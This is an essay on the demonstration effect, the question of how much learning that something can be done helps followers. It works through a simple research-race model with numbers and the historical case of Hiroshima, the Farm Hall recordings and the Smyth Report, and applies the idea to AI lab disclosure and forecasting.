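# The demonstration effect: does knowing that something can be done matter more than knowing how?

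## What is the demonstration effect, and why would it be a leak?

The demonstration effect is the change in what other people attempt or achieve once they learn that something has been done. The standard example is the atomic bomb. By 1940 physicists knew that splitting uranium might set off an explosive chain reaction, but not whether this could be made into a usable weapon. After the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, every physicist knew that it could. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), called this "the great disclosure".

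Governments, companies and scientists who fear that a discovery will help a rival or be used to do harm usually keep details such as blueprints, recipes and computer code secret. If the demonstration effect is large, announcing the discovery gives away much of what they are trying to protect. Writers have argued this about nuclear weapons since the early 1950s and, more recently, about artificial intelligence.

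### What a follower can know

Suppose a bakery starts selling a gluten-free baguette with a crisp crust and an airy crumb, which the other bakers in town had thought impossible. A rival could learn several different things about it.

Feasibility knowledge is knowing that a thing can be done, without knowing how. The rival has it once she tastes the loaf. Direction knowledge is knowing which of several candidate approaches worked. The rival, who has been wavering between eggs, gums and psyllium husk (a plant fibre that holds water), gains it when a delivery driver mentions sacks of psyllium. Method knowledge is the detail needed to carry out the approach, such as quantities, order of mixing and oven temperatures.

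A baker whose loaves collapse even though she has the recipe lacks tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins (2001) defines this as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. He lists five kinds. One is a trick of the trade that an expert keeps quiet about. Another is a habit whose importance the expert has never noticed, such as always resting the dough beside a warm oven, which a visitor may copy without either of them realising it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reports Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's distinction between tacit knowledge and explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store, copy and send to strangers. This makes a recipe easier for a spy to steal than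 a feel for dough.

### The ladder of disclosure

The first bakery can let out more or less of what it has, and so can an AI laboratory. We can picture the possible amounts as a ladder with five rungs. Compute is the processing used to train or run an AI model. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it.

| Rung | In the bakery | What a follower gains | What a follower must still supply |
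|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A sign in the window | Word that the thing is possible, if she believes it | Approach, details, skill, resources |
| Result with measurements | The loaf on sale | Firmer grounds for belief, and a standard to aim at | Approach, details, skill, resources |
| Description of the method | A magazine article about the loaf | The approach and its main steps | Unreported settings, skill, resources |
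| Code | The exact program for mixer and oven | A working procedure | Ingredients and equipment (for AI: data and compute), some skill |
| Weights | A crate of part-baked loaves | The capability itself | An oven (for AI: a computer able to run the model) |

Real releases don't fit neatly on this ladder. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals and governments might abuse AI, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) point out that many groups publish source code but omit the settings that make it work well. A company can also let customers query a model on its own servers without showing them the code. That is close to the second rung, because outsiders can measure the result themselves, though a determined customer may be able to reconstruct part of the model from its answers.

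The same 2018 report contains an early drawing of the ladder, with three points along a line of increasing openness: a vague description of the achievement; pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-ordinary language; and source code with trained models and tutorials. The skill needed to reproduce the result falls as openness increases and, according to the text, so does the compute. The drawing isn't based on data, and Brundage and colleagues left open whether anyone could say something precise about how much skill each kind of disclosure saves.

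The line also begins at the vague description, so it has no point for hearing nothing. It therefore leaves out the demonstration effect, which is the change from hearing nothing to hearing that it worked.

How much each rung helps depends on the ability of the person receiving the information. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, in which publication most helps people who can apply a piece of knowledge but lack the expertise to discover it themselves. A strong insight matters most to capable groups who fell just short of finding it. Code matters more to weaker groups, because strong ones could rebuild it from the paper. In the bakery, a master baker who had nearly given up might gain a lot from the sign in the window, while a home cook would gain nothing from the sign but a lot from the crate.

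### Where a demonstration sits among information hazards

The term for this kind of danger, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Calling something an information hazard does not imply that it should be kept secret. Bostrom catalogued such harms but expressly declined to estimate how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of openness.

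He classifies the hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three of these forms apply to demonstrations. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. His example is using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard comes from pointing out potent information, even when it is already public. An adversary has countless ways to do harm to search through, and anyone who singles out the promising ones shortens that search. Clumsy concealment can do the same, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is worth having.

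Bostrom mentions demonstrations under idea hazard. He writes that sometimes "the mere demonstration" that a thing is possible makes it likelier that somebody will try to replicate it and succeed. The classification is a little awkward, because physicists in 1945 already had the idea of a fission bomb and gained confidence in it from the demonstration. Demonstrating something that specialists have long imagined looks at least as much like an attention hazard, since it draws attention to an idea already in the open literature. In the bakery example, the recipe card is a data hazard, the tip about psyllium is an idea hazard and the queue outside the door is an attention hazard. The loaf on the shelf is the demonstration, and it falls somewhere between an idea hazard and an attention hazard.

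A leak can do damage even if nobody means harm. Bostrom has a separate category, the competitiveness hazard, for cases in which a competitor learns something that makes it stronger and so weakens one's own position. Much of the worry about AI laboratories concerns this kind of hazard.

### Three ways a demonstration can act

The most obvious route is through belief, because people work longer on a problem when they are sure it has a solution. According to Collins, other things being equal, the more certain scientists are that someone else's result is genuine, the longer they will keep trying to repeat it. A physicist who had regularly built helium–neon lasers told him that getting one started takes so much patience that nobody would believe it possible without knowing beforehand, but "once you know it will go you can do it."

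People don't always believe a result they hear about, though. For about 20 years a Moscow group reported that sapphire crystals, once struck, ring far longer than Western laboratories could get them to, and some Western physicists doubted it. In 1998 a Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow. They never saw the record measurement made, but they saw how carefully the Russians worked and came home convinced. They stayed convinced through months of failure and matched the result in 1999. Collins's case doesn't show the effect of belief alone, because the Russians also passed on technique during the visits. But it does show that knowledge of feasibility comes in degrees, and that an announcement from a source nobody trusts provides very little of it.

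A demonstration can also narrow the search. The news that a thing works rules out only the possibility that it cannot be done at all, but other information usually comes with that news. The loaf has a price, a texture and perhaps a list of ingredients, and the rival knows roughly when the bakery started work and what equipment it owns. Each fact rules out some approaches, so what looks like pure feasibility knowledge often includes direction knowledge. This makes the effect hard to measure, and the problem will come up again in nearly every case.

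The remaining route is motive and money. The rival baker may have been certain for years that the loaf was possible but had no funds to try until her bank manager saw the queue for it. In AI this is often called hype, which Ben Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, defines as attention combined with a belief that the thing is promising, either worth replicating or a sign of a direction worth pursuing. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) similarly warns that a developer who shares safety test results before a product's release could tip off competitors, who might then rush their own releases and spend less time on safety. This could happen even if the competitors learned nothing technical, because feeling behind would be enough.

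### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that the most valuable thing a publication can leak is the knowledge that something can be done, so withholding the method protects little once the result is out. The classic statement comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He argued that the most useful thing a codebreaker can know is that the message is not gibberish. In the same way, the biggest single piece of information anyone could make public about atomic explosives was that they exist. He also claimed, without offering a calculation, that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "already some fifty per cent of his way" there.

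A modern version comes from EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*. EleutherAI began as a volunteer collective that set out to build an openly available counterpart to GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI described in a 2020 paper. It argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release was done the moment that paper was published, adding, "The only secret was that it was possible." But in the same passage, EleutherAI says the paper showed how simple such a model was to build, which is at least direction knowledge.

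Wiener and EleutherAI also mean different things by "most valuable." Wiener's "largest single item" means that learning that the bomb exists helps a follower more than any other single disclosure would. EleutherAI's 99% is a much stronger claim, that what the paper revealed outweighs everything OpenAI went on to withhold, including the weights.

The weak claim is that knowing something can be done is one real leak among others, and that its size varies with the technology and the follower. Method, tacit skill or money may matter more. Bostrom writes "sometimes", so he commits himself only to this weak claim.

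Four kinds of evidence would help to tell the claims apart:

- **Who followed.** The record has to include those who heard the news and got nowhere, which histories of successful followers tend to leave out.
- **How fast they followed.** The usual measure is lead time, the interval between a first achievement and the first comparable one by someone else.
- **What they had been given.** A follower who had only the announcement is far better evidence for the strong claim than one who had the paper and the code.
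- **What they were already doing.** If the rival's baguette appears three weeks after the first, she may be a brilliant imitator, or she may have been testing recipes for a year.

That last item complicates simple accounts the most. Replication means reproducing a known result on purpose, while independent discovery means reaching it without having learned that anyone else had. Independent discovery is common enough to need ruling out. Wiener recalled an integral equation that arose in three unrelated secret projects during the war. Each had to solve it afresh, which he estimated took six months to a year or more. Cottier's companion post, *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"* (2022), makes a similar point about AI. Two groups drawing on the same earlier work may arrive at the same idea, and how much a publication changed depends on how likely that was. Nonlinear,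 an organisation that summarised the writing on information hazards, uses "counterfactual rarity" for the same consideration, meaning how many people already know a thing or soon will regardless.

Even with good records, the routes are hard to separate. Cottier's best guess was that knowing of GPT-3 sped up language-model work at two rival laboratories by six months, with a range of one to eighteen months. He could not say whether the speedup came from inside knowledge, the published paper, the excitement that followed or some mixture.

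### Why the claim reaches forecasts and charts

An AI forecast predicts when AI systems will be able to do something, or how capable they will be by a given date. A trend chart plots past measurements, such as the compute used to train each notable model, against time, and a forecaster may extend the line. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page describes a public database of more than 3,700 machine-learning models from 1950 onwards. Using such records, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that if growing compute drives progress, then extrapolating compute, and the investment, data and electricity it requires, predicts the near future of the field. Other forecasts use more elaborate models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts how Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the compute needed to train something like a human brain, treated better algorithms as extra compute, and reached a median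 date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence.

Although a forecast demonstrates nothing, because the thing has not happened yet, a reader might take from it much of what a follower takes from a demonstration, including a reason to think that spending will pay off, a direction to spend in (more compute), and a graph to show investors. People have therefore extended the claim to trend research, which measures past progress and projects it forward. The concern also applies to tests of what models can do now. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* suggests that developers could report only when a model passes some high threshold of dangerous capability, which avoids giving out finer detail. When Epoch AI was founded, a commenter on its launch post, *Announcing Epoch*, argued for more openness at the margin, but held that Epoch and others who work on AI strategy remain responsible for considering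 how their work could do harm.

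## How much should it help to know only that something is possible?

Wiener's "fifty per cent" was a guess, but for a simplified project a short calculation can show how much the knowledge helps. It considers separately how a demonstration might change whether a team starts work and how long the work takes.

### One team and one method

Suppose a team thinks a project has probability p of being feasible. If it is feasible, success comes at random, at an average rate of λ per year of work. If it isn't, success never comes. A year of work costs c, and success pays V and ends the project. At any moment, the team expects work to bring in money at a rate of pλV a year, so it continues only while pλV is greater than c, which means while p is above c/(λV).

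Take λ = 0.2, V = $200 million and c = $5 million. The threshold is then 5/(0.2 × 200), or 0.125.

Each year of work without success lowers p. The chance of t years without success is e^(−λt) if the project is feasible and 1 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, t such years multiply the odds of feasibility, p/(1−p), by e^(−λt). With these numbers, five years of failure cut the odds to about 37% of what they were.

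A team of doubters who put the chance at 0.10 would spend $5 million a year for an expected $4 million, so they never start and therefore never find out whether they were wrong. When someone else demonstrates the thing, their p rises to 1. A year's work is now worth $40 million to them, so they begin and can expect to take five years (1/λ).

A team that starts at p = 0.60 has odds of 1.5. It quits when p falls to 0.125, where the odds are 1 to 7, or 10.5 times lower. That takes ln(10.5)/0.2, or about 11.8 years, and by then the team has a 90% chance of having succeeded if the project is feasible. A demonstration keeps the team from quitting only in the other 10% of cases, and it doesn't speed up the team's work.

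In general, the chance that a team gives up on a feasible project is the odds of feasibility at which it would quit divided by the odds it started with. Teams with a high ratio most need to be told that the project is possible.

| Belief at the start | Years of failure before quitting | Chance of success without a demonstration, if feasible | What a demonstration adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Never starts | 0% | 100 points |
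| 0.20 | 2.8 | 43% | 57 points |
| 0.60 | 11.8 | 90% | 10 points |
| 0.90 | 20.7 | 98% | 2 points |

Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, analysed a closely related model, a race in which the first success ends the game and nobody knows at the outset whether success is possible. When results arrive at once, everyone invests fully until the shared belief that success is possible falls to a threshold, then stops for good. That threshold is the cost divided by the product of the success rate and the prize. Delays in results raise it. They cite a median of 7.3 years between a new drug's first human trial and its approval. By their formula, a delay that long, with future money discounted at 5% a year, would lift the threshold for a lone team from 0.125 to about 0.18, so more doubters would need a demonstration before they invested.

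Their example of fading hope is the search for planets around other stars. Several teams had been looking since the 1970s. By 1992, when Didier Queloz began his doctorate with Michel Mayor, another decade of finding nothing had lowered everyone's hopes, though it had also driven off many competitors. Mayor and Queloz found the first such planet in 1995.

### Five methods, one of which works

Most research teams, like the rival baker, have several approaches to choose from. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) describes innovation as trial and error, in which only some research paths succeed.

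Suppose there are five candidate methods, at most one works, and the team has no idea which. The team splits its effort evenly, which is the best it can do, because any method it favoured would look less promising after each failure and effort should then move back to the others. Only a fifth of the work goes to the right method, so λ falls to 0.04.

This changes more than the speed. The threshold rises to 5/(0.04 × 200), or 0.625, so even the believers at 0.60 now stay at home. What each team does depends on what it learns:

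| What the team learns | Doubters (0.10) | Believers (0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never start | Never start |
| Only which method to use, if any works | Never start | Work for up to 11.8 years, with a 90% chance of success if feasible |
| Only that it is feasible | Start, and expect 25 years | Start, and expect 25 years |
| Both | Start, and expect 5 years | Start, and expect 5 years |

Roughly, knowing that something is possible determines whether a team begins, and knowing the method determines how long the work takes. But in one case in the table, knowing the direction alone is enough to get a team started. The believers were put off by how wide the search was, and pointing them to the right method removes that obstacle even if they remain unsure that it will work.

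The same numbers allow a rough test of the strong claim. Learning only that the project is feasible is worth $75 million to either team, which is the $200 million prize less 25 years of work at $5 million a year. Also learning the right method adds another $100 million. For the doubters, learning only which method to try is worth nothing, so feasibility is the most valuable single fact they could learn, as Wiener held. For the believers, learning only the method is worth about $158 million if the project is in fact feasible, more than twice what they gain from learning only that it is feasible. EleutherAI's version, in which the news is worth more than everything withheld, fails for both teams on these numbers. It would hold for the doubters if there were only one plausible method, because they would already know which method to try.

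At the other extreme, a bare demonstration can be useless. With eight candidate methods, the search is expected to take 40 years and cost $200 million, as much as the prize is worth, so even a team certain that the thing is possible has no reason to begin.

These results depend on how the search works. If a single trial could rule out a method for good, a team would need three trials on average to find the right one out of five, so being told the right method would save it less time.

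### How convincing the news has to be

The calculations so far assume that a demonstration raises p to 1. Real announcements are less certain, and how much certainty a team needs depends on how many candidate methods it has. With one method, the doubters' odds that the project is feasible have to rise only from 1 to 9 to 1 to 7. A rumour would be enough if they thought they were 1.3 times as likely to hear it if the project was feasible as if it wasn't. With five methods, the odds have to rise fifteenfold, which would take strong evidence.

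A false report that something is possible can also spur research for a while. In *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, Hussain describes how Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, at the University of Utah, announced in 1989 that a single experiment had produced energy by fusion at room temperature. They had not verified the result, because they had heard that an Italian team was close behind. Many attempts to reproduce the experiment followed, but most failed, and research tapered off to a low, steady level. This fits the odds rule, since the announcement raised belief that cold fusion was possible and each failure lowered it.

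Hussain's own model also gives reason to doubt the sharp line between teams that start and teams that don't, which comes from the fixed cost of $5 million a year. In Hussain's model cost rises with effort, so a little work is always worth doing, and a firm's effort equals its belief in feasibility multiplied by the effort it would make if it were certain. By that rule a demonstration would raise the doubters' effort tenfold and the believers' by two thirds. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, likewise found that firms cut their research spending gradually as they become less hopeful, and may then leave the race. The gain to believers is therefore probably larger than the first table suggests, though still much smaller than the gain to doubters.

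### When the demonstrator is a competitor

Another assumption in the model is that a second success is worth as much as the first. This is a fair assumption for a government that wants its own weapon but a poor one for a company seeking a patent.

Suppose that, in the single-method case, a competitor's success leaves only part of the $200 million. The doubters will start as long as more than $25 million remains. The believers, who already valued a year's work at $24 million, will find the project less attractive than before if less than $120 million remains. The same news can therefore draw in the doubters and discourage the believers.

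Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, identified these opposing effects. When a rival succeeds at an intermediate stage, a firm falls behind and becomes less likely to win. But the rival's success may also be a sign that the project is easier than the firm had feared, which Choi summed up as "If you can do that, why not me?" Earlier models of research races left out this encouragement because they assumed the project could be done.

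*Dynamic R&D Competition under Information Asymmetry* (Sarıkaya, 2011), a master's thesis that builds on Choi's model, describes a two-stage race between two firms with a single prize at the end. The first stage may be impossible, and when one firm completes it, both learn that it can be done. The firm left behind is discouraged if the difficulty was known in advance, but stays in the race longer if it wasn't. Hussain makes the stronger claim that the result shows the follower speeding up. Sarıkaya's reading seems safer, because in the thesis each firm spends at a constant rate and chooses only when to quit.

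Whether a rival's early success encourages or discourages a firm depends on how much the product is worth. Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, model a race that firms can leave and rejoin. The first firm's success drives the other out when the product is worth relatively little, but when it is worth a lot, the laggard stays in and works at full intensity. The leader would rather have no competitor, so the prospect of encouraging one makes early success less attractive. Near the point where laggards switch from leaving to staying, a small fall in the product's value can even increase early research.

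Their real-world case is superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in very cold materials. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who worked at an IBM laboratory according to Sarıkaya, announced a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin, a temperature that had seemed out of reach. Physicists concluded that other materials might superconduct at even higher temperatures. In 1987 another group presented one that did so at about 90 kelvin, and hundreds of scientists, from Nobel laureates to new graduate students, joined the search. The rush is good evidence that a demonstration can set people to work, but weaker evidence for the effect of feasibility knowledge alone, because physicists also learned from the 1986 result to look at ceramics.

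If good news keeps a competitor in the race, a firm has a motive to hide it. Firms in Choi's model couldn't, because each automatically saw the other's progress. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) lets firms choose whether to disclose. A firm that solves the first stage early announces it and collects the reward for being first. A firm that solves it late keeps quiet, because its rival has heard nothing, is growing steadily more pessimistic and will soon give up. Disclosure in this model reveals the solution as well as the fact that one exists, so it doesn't isolate the demonstration effect. But the model gives a reason why silence might be most valuable when a competitor is close to quitting.

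### Waiting for someone else to try

In a passage that Dosis and Muthoo quote, Choi also noticed that this kind of race could become a waiting game, in which each firm would prefer to let the others go first and join in only if they do well.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) worked this out in full in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. Each player divides effort between two slot machines (the "bandits"), a safe one with a known payoff and a risky one that pays out at random times if it is good and never if it is bad. The risky machines are either all good or all bad, and the players see one another's choices and results. Once any risky machine pays out, everyone knows they are all good. Until then, the players' shared odds that the risky machines are good fall by the same exponential rule as before, applied to the group's combined effort. The paper gives the example of oil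 companies exploring a new site, where one company's strike brings in all the others.

They proved that players who base their choices only on the current shared belief always experiment less efficiently than they would if they cooperated, because each is tempted to leave the experimenting to the others. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, experimentation stops at exactly the belief at which a single player would have stopped, so ten players do the same total amount of work before giving up as one would. Their formula for that total gives the 11.8 years, which is the work the whole group would do between them with a starting belief of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.125.

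No one keeps experimenting in the hope of drawing the others in, either, because a single success reveals everything and a pioneer who has had one learns nothing further from its followers. According to Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, such an "encouragement effect" requires that the pioneer's extra work make others more likely to return to the risky option, and that what they do there be valuable to the pioneer. Both conditions could hold when one success leaves some doubt.

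If this is right, the demonstration effect begins when teams expect a demonstration, before one happens. Teams that expect to hear about a competitor's result have a reason to wait for it. Some of the rush that follows a success may be work that teams would have done earlier if they hadn't expected news.

The need for a demonstration also depends heavily on the assumption that a success ends the project. In Keller and colleagues' set-up, players go on collecting after the first payout, so they have more to gain from trying. Suppose that each success pays $200 million, that successes keep coming at the same rate, that the safe alternative pays $5 million a year, and that players discount future money at 10%. By their formula, a lone player would then give up only when the probability that the project can work fell to about 0.045. The doubters at 0.10 would start without any demonstration and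 give up after about four years without a success.

### Which teams gain most

Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes a Goldilocks zone of actors who can use a piece of knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. The small model has its own version of this zone when the prize and yearly cost stay the same, there is again only one candidate method, and teams differ in how fast they would succeed. A team that would need more than 40 years on average doesn't start even when it is certain that the thing is possible, because the work would cost more than the prize. Teams that put the chance of feasibility at 0.10 start without a demonstration only if they would need less than four years. A bare demonstration therefore prompts the teams that would need from four to 40 years to start. Their gains vary widely. A team that would need five years can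 expect to make $175 million, while one that would need 33 years can expect to make about $35 million.

The upper edge of the zone depends on what teams believed before the demonstration. If every team puts the chance at 0.60, those that would need less than 24 years have already started, so the demonstration brings in only those that would need 24 to 40 years. If every team puts it at 0.01, only teams that could finish in about five months start unprompted, so almost every capable team is inside the zone.

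This last case resembles what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Einstein case", in which only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery. Independent discovery is then no longer a factor, and the zone extends up to very capable people. (In the opposite "script kiddie" case, named after amateur hackers who run other people's code, the knowledge is so easy to apply that the zone extends down to people with little skill.) But the strong groups in the Einstein case miss the discovery because they lack the expertise, while those in the model have the expertise and don't think the discovery is worth trying for. Judging who would benefit from a bare announcement therefore requires knowing what the ablest outsiders believe as well as what they can do.

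### Money, skill and rivalry

Everyone in the model can spend $5 million a year for as long as they like. Suppose instead that the team facing five methods has money for only five years. Its chance of succeeding in that time is 18% if it knows only that the project is feasible, and 63% if it also knows the method.

More money can make up for not knowing which method works. If spending five times as much makes the work go five times as fast, a team that knows only that the thing is possible can pursue all five methods at full strength and expect to finish in five years. It still spends $125 million in all, compared with $25 million for a team that knows the method. A demonstration that persuades a funder to spend more could therefore shorten the work, which knowing that the thing is possible can't do by itself. The assumption of a proportional speedup is generous, because large sums seldom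 speed up research that much.

The model also gives the same λ to every team that has the right method, which ignores differences in tacit knowledge and, in AI, access to compute. A team short of either would have a lower λ, which might be too low to make starting worthwhile.

Finally, V is treated as fixed, but seeing a competitor succeed may raise it. A government may want a weapon more once an enemy has one, and a company may fear losing its customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competing AI laboratories, separates this motive from two other influences on how fast the laboratories race: how heavily they discount the future, and the risk of disaster that each imposes on the others.

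Suppose a competitor's success doubles V to $400 million, and that there are ten candidate methods. At the old prize, a team that was certain the thing was possible would have expected $4 million from a year's work and stayed out. It now expects $8 million and starts. It starts because it has more to lose from being left behind, and would do so even if it had known all along that the thing was possible. An observer who saw a burst of work soon after a demonstration might mistakenly attribute it to the news that the thing could be done.

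## What did Hiroshima reveal, and what did the Smyth Report add?

The atomic bomb is the case Wiener and Smyth both had in mind, and it involved two disclosures. The first was the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The second came six days later, when the War Department published the Smyth Report, a long official account of how American scientists had gone about building the bomb. The bombing came close to a bare demonstration, while the report supplied a good deal of direction knowledge. Because they came so close together, it is hard to say what a follower gained from each.

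### What physicists knew by 1940

According to Smyth's 1962 essay, scientists everywhere knew much more than the idea of a chain reaction when the American project got under way in 1940. They knew that a rare isotope of uranium split more readily than the common one, and they understood the principles of every method the Americans later used to separate the two. They also expected plutonium, which nobody had yet isolated, to behave like the rare isotope. Their doubts about a usable weapon were mostly about cost and time. According to the physicist Klaus Gottstein, Werner Heisenberg, the leading figure in German nuclear research, had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was feasible in principle. But he thought it would take many years, which put it beyond Germany's means in wartime and probably beyond its enemies' means too. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael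 Frayn's Copenhagen*, points out that anyone deciding in 1941 whether a bomb could be made quickly was making a prediction. The Americans bet that it could, and the Germans judged that it wasn't worth the risk and expense. Wellerstein thinks the American decision is the unusual one that needs explaining. If the American schedule had slipped by a few months, there would have been no bomb to use in the war.

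Hiroshima therefore revealed roughly what a bomb cost and how long it took to build, as well as that one was possible. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) calls feasibility one of the project's most important secrets. Governments had not known whether a bomb would take years or decades, and one that gave up too soon would lose everything it had spent. He puts American spending at $1.83 billion, about nine days of the country's war spending, and the period of all-out effort at three years. In the simple model, the news raised p to 1 and also gave outsiders some idea of λ and c.

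Some scientists on the project had foreseen this and argued against using the bomb. Thorfin Hogness, who directed chemistry at the project's Chicago laboratory, described their argument in a late 1945 article that University of Chicago Magazine has reprinted. They reasoned that if nobody saw a bomb go off, other countries might assume the project had failed and not try to build one. The objections were that the secret would get out anyway, that the government had to account for the $2 billion it had spent, and that many Americans might die if the bomb wasn't used. Hogness thought the proposal impractical, and after the bombs were dropped he considered the greatest secret gone: "every power on earth knows that it can be done and must be done."

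That sentence runs two things together: "can be done" is feasibility knowledge, and "must be done" is a motive.

### The night at Farm Hall

The best record of how experts reacted to Hiroshima before the Smyth Report came out is from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British were holding ten German scientists and secretly recording their conversations. GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* covers the evening of 6 August and the hours after it. Shortly before dinner, the officer in charge told Otto Hahn, the chemist who had discovered fission, about the bomb, and Hahn told the rest. They didn't believe it. In an excerpt printed in Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics*, Heisenberg suggested that some dilettante had bluffed the Americans. They accepted the news after hearing the BBC's official announcement at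 nine o'clock.

They started at once to work out how the Americans had done it, using the size of the workforce and the sums of money to infer possible ways of separating the isotopes. They suggested at least two methods that the Americans had used and at least one that the Americans had not.

That night Heisenberg told Hahn that he had never worked out how much material a bomb would need, because he had never believed that anyone could get it pure enough. The estimate he then improvised was far too large. On 14 August he presented his colleagues with the outline of a proper calculation, and Bernstein and Cassidy see no convincing evidence that he had done it during the war. A problem he had left alone for years took him about a week once he knew that a bomb could be built. But he had also been reading the newspapers since 7 August, and he was a prisoner with free time and a reputation to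 repair. The theory he worked out was also only a tiny part of the work of making a bomb.

The recordings also offer evidence about why the Germans had not gone further, though the speakers had reasons to shade the truth. Within hours, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said they had failed because, on principle, they hadn't wanted to succeed. Hahn replied that he didn't believe it. If Weizsäcker was right, proof of feasibility would have made no difference to the Germans, because doubt was not what had stopped them. The Federation of American Scientists accepted a version of his story in 1994, writing that the Germans had "quietly dragged their feet." According to Wellerstein, most historians reject it because there is no proof and the Germans had worked hard. Bernstein and Cassidy conclude that the scientists had convinced themselves that a bomb was out of reach in wartime Germany,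 partly for sound economic reasons and partly because they overestimated some technical difficulties.

The less guarded remarks on the recordings fit that conclusion. Erich Bagge, who had worked on isotope separation, admired the Americans for "having the courage to risk so many millions." He said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, all its physicists would have had their heads cut off. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the moral courage to ask the government for 120,000 men. The German physicists resemble the doubters in the model, except that they also risked personal punishment if they failed.

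Heisenberg assumed that other countries would build the bomb too. He wondered whether the Americans would use their new power to control Russia or wait until Stalin had copied the bomb, and he thought the Soviet Union had physicists good enough to do it. Hahn objected that the Americans and British were far ahead at separating isotopes.

### What changed in Moscow

The Soviet Union already had a bomb project before Hiroshima, led by the physicist Igor Kurchatov. According to Ord, its official nuclear programme began in 1939, lost priority when Germany invaded in 1941, and had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff by 1943. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin's government placed the work under a special committee headed by Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police. FAS quotes Stalin as telling Kurchatov and others to "provide us with atomic weapons in the shortest possible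 time," because Hiroshima had shaken the world and destroyed the balance of power. Kurchatov's assistant, Igor Golovin, recalled that everyone thought only of finishing before an American bomb fell on them.

Ord attributes this expansion to the knowledge that a bomb was feasible, since Hiroshima was undeniable proof that the money would not be wasted. But in the words FAS quotes, Stalin talked about power and Golovin about fear, and neither mentioned any earlier doubt that a bomb would work. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, who got out of the project after quarrelling with Beria, similarly said in the 1980s that he had known his country would have to have the bomb because the United States had it. Soviet leaders had also been receiving secret reports on the American project for years, and had expanded their own during the war, before anyone had a bomb to demonstrate.

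Ord has a point, since an agent's report may be mistaken or planted in a way that a destroyed city can't be. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who passed information to the Soviet Union while working in Canada, later said he had wanted to "make sure it was taken seriously." He gave his contact a small sample of enriched uranium, which was a kind of demonstration. He evidently thought in early 1945 that Moscow still needed persuading.

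The end of the war also freed people and factories. The Red Army had captured uranium in Germany, and according to Ord, Kurchatov said it brought forward the first Soviet plutonium-producing reactor by about a year. So the burst of Soviet work after Hiroshima had at least four causes: proof that a bomb could be built, alarm that the Americans had one, the end of the war, and a better supply of uranium. It seems most plausible that the bombing greatly changed Stalin's priorities but had very little effect on Kurchatov's physics.

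### Why the Americans published a report

After first using the atomic bomb, the US government took the unusual step of publishing a book about it, the Smyth Report. Scientists and the military favored publication for opposite reasons, which Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, calls the scientists' argument and the military argument.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American war research, proposed the report because citizens would soon have to decide what to do about atomic energy and needed information to do so. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted a clear line between what was public and what was secret. About 500,000 people had worked on the bomb, and he feared that if they didn't know what they could say, the secrets would come out in many small leaks. Under his arrangement, people could talk about anything in the report but had to assume that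 everything else was still secret. Both arguments appear in the report's opening pages, reproduced in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Smyth Report*. In the preface, Smyth writes that citizens can carry out their responsibilities wisely only if they are informed. In the foreword, Groves threatens anyone who discloses or seeks more with "severe penalties under the Espionage Act." Smyth later called it curious that people who wanted to release as much as possible and people who wanted to release as little as possible had supported the same document.

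Smyth took on the report in March 1944, with no assurance that it would be published. At first he wrote without regard to secrecy, expecting to cut later. In the spring of 1945 Smyth, Groves and Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, drew up what Wellerstein describes as the first declassification rules for the bomb. An item could go in if it was already known, if it was fairly obvious, or if it had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs.

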